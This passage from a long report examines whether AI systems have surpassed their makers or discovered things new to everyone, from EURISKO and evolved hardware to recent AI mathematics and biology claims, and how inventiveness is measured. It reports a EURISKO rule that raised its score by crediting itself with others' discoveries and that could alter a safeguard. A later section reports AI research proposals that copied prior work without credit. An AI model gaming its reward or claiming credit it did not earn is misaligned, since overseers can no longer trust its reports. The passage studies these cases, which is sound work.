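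Shin's team could not run a controlled trial because it was studying past games. It graded the players with a program of the same general kind as those they had begun learning from. A player who copied the program would therefore score well. But the program played far better than any professional, so moving closer to its choices probably did mean playing better.

Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tested more directly whether people can learn from a program, using AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept those that rarely showed up in human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples. The grandmasters tried a set of puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the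 first set.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. But even if the result only partly holds, AlphaZero had found ideas in chess that players near the top of the game didn't know, and people could learn some of them.

### EURISKO

The main example from before the era of neural networks is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of Traveller, a futuristic war game. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat had never played Traveller before the tournament, so the program could surpass him without being very good, but it had to be good to beat the other entrants.

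Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships, with about 50 choices to make for each ship. Lenat says in *EURISKO* (1983) that he entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had used a computer model to look for the best fleet, and it had recommended a similar one.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner, tested them on past battles, and used the rules that passed to guide the next alterations. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles.

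The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange and sank only five, but it had so many ships that the enemy ran out first. It also included a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO identified the value of such a ship when a lifeboat survived a simulated battle in which the rest of its fleet sank.

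The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. It had learned a general rule of thumb, to choose solutions that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. This still applied under the new rules and helped it find the new design. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won a third time.

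Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and EURISKO about 40%. Every morning he had gone through the night's results, removing rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone. The split is his impression, and nobody ran EURISKO without him for comparison.

The discoveries were also narrow. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat called such finds loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare. He thought EURISKO had done well partly because few people had explored the game's possibilities and the program had no common sense to mislead it.

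It did much worse in elementary mathematics, which people have explored for centuries. In 500 hours it considered about 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, but it found no powerful new rules specific to the subject. Its predecessor AM had rediscovered prime numbers, but the share of good ideas among AM's finds fell from 62.5% to less than 10% as it moved away from Lenat's starting concepts.

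Lenat had built EURISKO to solve this problem by improving its own rules for discovery, an early attempt at recursive self-improvement. It found some useful rules, but its attempts to change the code that controlled it always produced bugs. One new rule reached almost the maximum score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers. Because EURISKO's rules could also alter an ordinary safeguard, Lenat had to put part of the code out of their reach. Looking back on the excitement over AM, Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

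### An evolved antenna and an evolved circuit

EURISKO combined random changes with rules about which changes to try. Evolutionary search, in its basic form, leaves out the rules. Engineers at NASA used it to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. The antenna had to fit into a small space and send a strong enough signal over a wide range of angles. The search went as follows:

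1. The engineers chose a way to describe designs. Each arm of the antenna was a list of instructions to a machine that bends wire, for example "go forward 1 cm, turn 40 degrees, go forward 0.5 cm". Four copies of the arm made up the antenna.
2. A computer generated a population of random lists, nearly all of which described bad antennas.
3. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and a formula turned its performance into one score.
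4. The computer picked designs to be parents and favoured those with better scores.
5. It made new designs by altering a parent, say by changing the 40-degree turn to 55, or by joining part of one parent's list to part of another's.
6. It scored the new designs and repeated the process for many generations.
7. The engineers built the best designs and measured them.

The search needs a graded score because each test has to show partial progress, which is also why Ashby's machine needed to test components separately. With a graded score, the computer can keep a bad design that is slightly better than the others and build on it.

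The evolved antenna looked like a bent paper clip, and few antenna engineers would have drawn it. In tests, a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a pair of the more conventional helical antennas that a contractor had designed for the same mission. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team evolved a new antenna in about a month. The work won a prize for human-competitive results, whose criteria the computer scientist John Koza had drawn up. However, the tests compared the evolved antenna with one contractor's design, which may not have been the best that people could do.

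Random changes work less well on more complicated designs. In Lenat's simulation of competing animals, random mutations produced almost no progress, but progress was rapid once the program learned which changes went well together. He also found that random changes to a large computer program nearly always broke it.

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search on a physical chip to find a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. One cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer than a signal takes to pass through a cell, so an engineer would normally want a clock or other timing parts. Thompson's computer started with 50 random circuits, loaded each onto the chip, and scored it by how differently it responded to the two tones.

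After a few thousand generations it had a circuit that did the job and used only about a third of the cells. Some of these cells had no connection that could affect the output in the usual way, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit apparently relied on physical properties of the chip that engineers normally try to keep from affecting their circuits. Thompson and a colleague later explained much of how it worked, but not all of it.

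The search tested every circuit on one patch of one chip, at the temperatures of one laboratory, so it did not select for circuits that would work elsewhere. Performance dropped when Thompson loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, and when the temperature went outside the range in which the circuit had evolved. About a hundred more generations adapted it to the new location. For a company selling tone detectors, an ordinary design that works on every chip would have been more useful.

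The table groups the cases by the ways of surpassing a designer described at the start of the report. "Skill" means doing better than the designer at a fixed task.

| Case | Maker's own level | What people supplied | Senses of surpassing met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Weak amateur | Rules, look-ahead, 38 features | Skill; new to the maker (the weights) |
| TD-Gammon | Not reported; compared with champions | Rules, learning method, expert features | Near the champions in skill; new to everyone (opening play) |
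| AlphaGo | Good amateur at best | Rules, human games, search method | Skill; new to everyone (some moves) |
| AlphaZero | Far below the program | Rules, learning and search methods | Skill; new to everyone (some strategic ideas) |
| EURISKO | Had never played | Game concepts, starting fleet, daily selection | Skill, with Lenat's help; new to everyone (the fleet) |
| Thompson's circuit | Expert, but not in circuits of this kind | Chip, tones, scoring rule | New to the maker, though it worked reliably only where it evolved |
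| ST5 antenna | Experienced engineers | Requirements, simulator, scoring formula | Skill, against one rival design; new to everyone (the shape) |

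## Have AI systems made discoveries that were new to everyone?

EURISKO won its tournaments partly because few people had explored the game. Mathematics is a harder test of whether a system can discover something new to everyone, because mathematicians publish what they find and have worked on some problems for more than a century. Since 2023, AI systems have answered questions that no expert who tried them had been able to answer. People contributed each time, for example by choosing the problem, writing the verifier, picking out the good outputs or checking whether someone had already found the answer.

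### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models often produce convincing falsehoods, so Google DeepMind paired one with a program that rejects wrong answers. Google DeepMind (2023) called the results of this system, FunSearch, the first discoveries made with a language model on open problems in the mathematical sciences. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes how FunSearch worked.

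FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line. On a 3-by-3 grid whose edges wrap around, the largest cap set has four points. The eight-dimensional version of this grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. The researchers wrote a program with its key function missing and a test that checks sets for lines. A language model wrote versions of the function, and the test scored the sets they built. FunSearch then gave the model some of the best versions and prompted it for another. One version built a cap set of 512 points.

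AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole programs. A user describes the problem, supplies a starting program, usually a poor one, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. The loop resembles the search for NASA's antenna, except that a language model proposes the changes. NASA's program changed the angle of a bend at random, while the model can try a technique from a paper in its training data. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs because they differ from the top-scoring ones, which helps prevent the search from settling on one design too early, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

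Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The 75% and 20% figures take failures into account, which companies often leave out. But every problem had answers that a program could score, so the figures don't apply to mathematics as a whole.

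*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. The method doesn't depend on DeepMind's models. An open-source rival, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. DeepMind has also applied AlphaEvolve to Google's training code, but outsiders can judge its mathematical results more easily.

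### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Splitting each 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks and using Strassen's method twice, first on the blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

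Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied to larger matrices, block by block. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices then grows roughly as n<sup>2.793</sup> instead of n<sup>2.807</sup>. Theorists knew methods with smaller exponents, but those are faster only for impractically large matrices.

DeepMind presented the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. Readers soon pointed out that Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman's method relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true for numbers but not for blocks, so it doesn't work block by block. DeepMind's claim therefore holds only for methods that work on blocks.

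Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon improved AlphaEvolve's method, producing one with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole had already cut the 5-by-5 case from 97 multiplications to 93 without a language model, by making small changes to known methods, and AlphaEvolve only equalled that. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14, so it fell short for two.

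### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The literature search was useful, but the solutions were not new.

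By the following summer, AI systems had solved problems that really were open. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a system on 353 Erdős problem statements written in Lean, and it resolved nine. These came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four as unambiguously resolved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and could be solved with simple variations on known techniques. But he regards the unit distance result and two others as a turning point, since many mathematicians had worked on those problems.

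Successes like these don't show how often AI succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, rarely disclose the cost, and leave unclear how much human experts steered the work. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, ran a test that avoids these shortcomings. From the 652 problems still open on his site, Bloom chose the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, up to 72 hours, and no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

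Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra a larger budget and more attempts, and it solved three more. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

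The test probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Bloom's list also leaves out the famous problems that AI had already solved. Astra resolved five questions that no mathematician could answer, with people supplying only the question and the checker, so it found something new to everyone.

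### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the speed of a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had proved that it can. The proof covers the two versions of the problem that allow a smooth outside force, labelled C and D in the official statement that Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* cites. It doesn't settle whether this can happen without such a force.

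According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. OpenAI had heard rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two had worked on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that their result came first. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, people contributed some of the ideas behind the proof as well as the choice of problem.

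Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is probably true, but Lean didn't check OpenAI's written proof.

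On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, nearly every result came from one instruction to one agent, though some took several attempts. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

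OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

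Other mathematicians disagree about the quality of the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI junk, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region earlier proofs couldn't reach, a partial step towards the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but he doubted that anyone yet understood it, according to 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026).

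OpenAI's check for earlier work was incomplete. Researchers told The Verge that others had already obtained some of the results, according to *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* in Tom's Hardware. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model does well only in certain areas or on certain kinds of problem.

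OpenAI has since claimed more discoveries, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists as a consistent theory. But five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct, so other experts can't judge it yet.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The evidence is much better for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a Lean community blog post by the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, declared "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. In October, Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis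 by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Alpöge says he supplied the approach. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers themselves, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He hasn't published a readable version of the proof, since the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

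Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Nearly every proof a person writes today does too, so this doesn't distinguish Claude from a human mathematician. A better reason not to give Claude all the credit is that an expert chose the approach. Nobody has shown that either Claude or Alpöge would have found the proof alone.

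### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and the company chose the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. An agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of them. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool.

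Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. He said the group had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier, by analysing the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic credits Claude with finding. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude. He worries that Anthropic used these drafts to train later models.

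Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic had acknowledged that the enzyme was known from earlier research, and claimed only the pattern beside it as new.

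If Mestre's account is accurate, the finding was not new to everyone, whether or not his drafts reached the model. If Anthropic's denial is also accurate, Claude independently found in under a day what specialists had found but not yet published. That would still be impressive, but without access to the training data, outsiders can't confirm that Claude worked independently. The finding's usefulness is also uncertain, because nobody has yet established what the system does. The biologist Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

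### Is this search or invention?

Someone could accept every verified result and still object that these systems only search, like the program that finds new primes by brute force. FunSearch's model wrote one function after another until a test showed that one built a larger cap set, which may look like the same kind of search with better guesses.

The quality of the guesses matters a great deal, though. A method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications needs 2,304 coefficients. Even if each were limited to −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>1,099</sup> combinations, far too many for any computer to try. AlphaEvolve succeeded because people gave it a numerical procedure that improves near misses, and its language model proposed sensible changes to that procedure. Knowing what is worth trying is a large part of a researcher's skill, and human researchers also learn much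 of it from other people's work.

People also discover things by proposing ideas and selecting among them. Ashby thought that geniuses stood out by rejecting bad ideas, and in 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought consists of blind variation and selective retention. If they are right, a machine that relies on search could still be inventive. But the search for primes also works by proposing and selecting, so their view doesn't show that every search is inventive. I think it is more useful to ask how much a system knows before its proposals are tested.

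By that standard, OpenAI's manuscripts are harder to dismiss than FunSearch's cap sets. If nearly every result came from one instruction to one agent, the model didn't write millions of proofs for a checker to sort through. OpenAI chose which results to publish, which makes the model look more reliable than it is, but that selection didn't produce the arguments in the proofs.

It is less clear whether the proofs contain new ideas. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it cannot show whether the proof is original. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a long time to distinguish such a change from a new idea.

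People also chose most of the questions. Bloom picked the 68 problems, and Anthropic's scientists directed Claude to one family of enzymes. OpenAI's manuscripts may be an exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did pose them, it was doing a kind of open-ended research, because no verifier can check whether a question is worth asking.

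## How can inventive ability be measured?

A proof checker such as Lean can't grade inventiveness. Psychologists, engineers and patent offices had ways of judging it long before language models existed, and AI researchers have since added expert ratings of research ideas. Each method measures part of inventiveness but can give a high score to a system that would be a poor researcher.

### New to the inventor, or new to history

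The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of new idea in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative unless somebody steered her towards it.

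A test of ability should look for psychological creativity, because having an idea second doesn't make a person less able. By this standard, Claude would deserve credit for the enzyme finding if it worked independently, even if the Copenhagen group made the finding first. Historical creativity is much easier to check, though, at least when the earlier work is published. A twelve-year-old can plausibly claim not to have read *Macbeth*, but a language model has almost certainly read the play and hundreds of essays about it, and outsiders can't find out what else was in its training data.

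### Creativity tests

Psychologists measure creativity with scored tests. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick, and are scored on how many they give and how rare those uses are. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking include similar exercises. Language models do well on both. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the Alternative Uses Task to 256 people and three chatbots, using four objects. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, but the best human answers equalled or beat the chatbots'.

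These tests are a poor measure of research ability, because nobody checks whether the unusual use works. Half of what they reward is novelty, which Ashby's kaleidoscope produces endlessly without rejecting any of it. Even among people, scores are only weakly related to creative achievement. Kyung Hee Kim's 2008 review of earlier studies found a correlation of about 0.22, so scores account for roughly 5% of the differences in achievement between people. Nobody has established even that weak a link for machines, and a model's training data may have included the tests and many sample answers.

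### Human-competitive results

John Koza, whose prize the NASA antenna won, wanted to judge machines' results by the same standard as people's. Genetic Programming Inc.'s *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* requires a result to earn that label on its own merits, not because an automated method produced it, by meeting at least one of eight criteria. *Analyzing a decade of Human-competitive ("HUMIE") winners*, by Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, lists them in short form. For example, a result qualifies if it matches a past patented invention, if a journal would publish it as a new scientific result, if it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty, or if it holds its own in a competition against people.

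Several of these criteria accept something that people had already invented. Genetic Programming Inc.'s *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* counts 21 results that duplicate or infringe an earlier patent and two that are patentable new inventions. A program that reinvents a patented circuit without having seen it is impressive, and Boden would call it psychologically creative if she were willing to apply the term to a program. But it has matched people on a problem they had already shown to be soluble and worth solving. The Human-Competitive Awards have since become stricter. Their current page lists four criteria, the first of which is that the result would qualify today as a patentable new invention.

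### The patent test and DABUS

Patent law requires something close to inventive ability, since an invention must be new, useful and not obvious. An examiner decides whether the invention would have been obvious to an imagined person of ordinary skill in the field who knows everything already published. Koza claimed in *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICMLA, that his programs' inventions showed the "illogical discontinuity from previous human work" that a patent requires.

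Many designers could be more inventive than that imaginary person, who has perfect knowledge but only ordinary imagination. The examiner also judges one invention at a time, without considering how many failures came before it. The standard may also change once ordinary engineers use AI models every day, because an invention that anyone could get by asking a model may start to count as obvious.

Patent offices and courts have also had to decide whether a machine can be an inventor. In 2018 and 2019 the American physicist Stephen Thaler began filing patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person under American law, and the UK Supreme Court ruled the same way under the Patents Act 1977 in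 December 2023. US guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool and "conception" as a human act, according to Mondaq's *The Final Word?*. Japan's top court also ruled against listing an AI as an inventor in March 2026, according to The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026).

The courts in these cases didn't examine whether machines can invent, though their rulings are sometimes taken to show that machines can't. The British judges took Thaler's account of how DABUS worked as given, because the patent office had no power to challenge it. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes them as saying that the appeal was not about whether inventions made autonomously by machines should be patentable. South Africa granted a patent without substantive examination, as R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to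 know* points out, so that decision is no evidence that DABUS can invent. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise that named Thaler as the inventor "who prompted" DABUS to create the invention.

### Asking experts to rate ideas

For open-ended research, the obvious method is to ask researchers whether an idea is any good. The most careful early attempt was *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to each write a research proposal about prompting language models, on topics such as factual accuracy and safety. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average.

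For each topic, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. It discarded near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals, and ran a tournament in which the model judged them in pairs. The researchers matched the top-ranked proposals by topic with human proposals and used a model to rewrite both sets in one style. In a small check, experts correctly identified the source of the rewritten proposals only half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 reviewers, who didn't know which proposals were AI-generated, wrote 298 reviews.

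On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but the study was too small to show whether that gap was real. Reviewers' overall scores followed novelty closely and had almost no relation to feasibility, so an exciting idea would have lost few points for being unworkable.

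The reviewers also often disagreed. When the researchers split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group put near the top and bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 66% among reviewers of full papers at a large AI conference in 2021.

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Without knowing the source of their idea, the researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing short papers, which 58 new reviewers scored blind.

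| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the projects were carried out, the human ideas kept most of their scores, while the AI ideas lost a point or two on every measure. The human ideas then scored higher on all four measures, though with so few projects that lead could be chance. The larger drop for AI ideas is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the first study's scores partly reflected how good the proposals sounded.

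### Plagiarism that reviewers missed

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the novelty scores. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI, most of them from the 2024 study's program, and asked them to assume that each was copied and look for the source. They then emailed the researchers behind the suspected sources, who confirmed that 12 documents (24%) either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases in which those researchers couldn't be reached.

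Two of the four proposals that the 2024 study had published as examples were among the confirmed cases. One described a "resonance graph", which was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under another name. The program had used a model to search for similar papers, compare them and remove copies, but this step discarded only about 1% of proposals. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the confirmed cases.

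People who set out to find plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more. More importantly, Gupta and Pruthi didn't put human proposals through the same search. Human researchers also reinvent things, so we don't know how far 24% is above the human rate. But the study shows that reviewers who judge novelty without looking hard for sources will miss copies.

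Newer studies suggest that giving a model the earlier paper isn't enough. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 175 proposals written by models that had been shown the paper containing the key idea. The model recognised that the paper was relevant in 137 of them, but gave it proper credit in only 61. The proposals claimed 71 differences from the earlier work, but 37 of these were already in it.

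A strict check instead rejects too many proposals. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested a rule that rejects a proposal if any of its central claims has already been published. The rule caught all 380 disguised copies in the test, but it also rejected 197 of 380 proposals whose source the researchers had removed from the comparison set. Nearly all good research contains old parts, so novelty has to be judged claim by claim.

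There is some evidence on the other side. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that systems that work in several steps copy less, based on high novelty ratings from six experts. But the study didn't search for sources the plans might have copied, so it has the weakness Gupta and Pruthi exposed.

### Do newer models do better?

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) brought the comparison up to November 2026, using a different design from the 2024 study. Six models wrote proposals using only papers published up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers then scored 96 of these proposals and 96 papers that researchers had published in 2026, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the AI proposals 39. The gap was smaller for presentation (63 against 58) and larger for expected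 success (71 against 50).

This looks like a reversal of the 2024 result, but the human ideas were much stronger this time. They came from published papers, whose authors had usually tried them and kept them, whereas the 2024 writers had mostly thought of theirs on the spot. The models were also mostly small or open, so the study is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Blinding was poor too, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, along with 39% of the human papers. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. This roughly matches the results from 2024 and 2025, when AI ideas read well but reviewers doubted that they would work.

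Zhong's team also measured, without using reviewers, how often a model's proposals matched what researchers went on to publish. The models reached 18% of the rate at which the human papers matched one another. This measure rewards a system for being predictable, and a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score zero. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched more human ideas than any other model but got the worst ratings from the reviewers.

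Replacing the experts with a model would make these evaluations much cheaper, but it doesn't work yet. The best automatic judge in the 2024 study agreed with reviewers 53.3% of the time. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI judges consistently rate model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagree.

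### Problems that affect every measure

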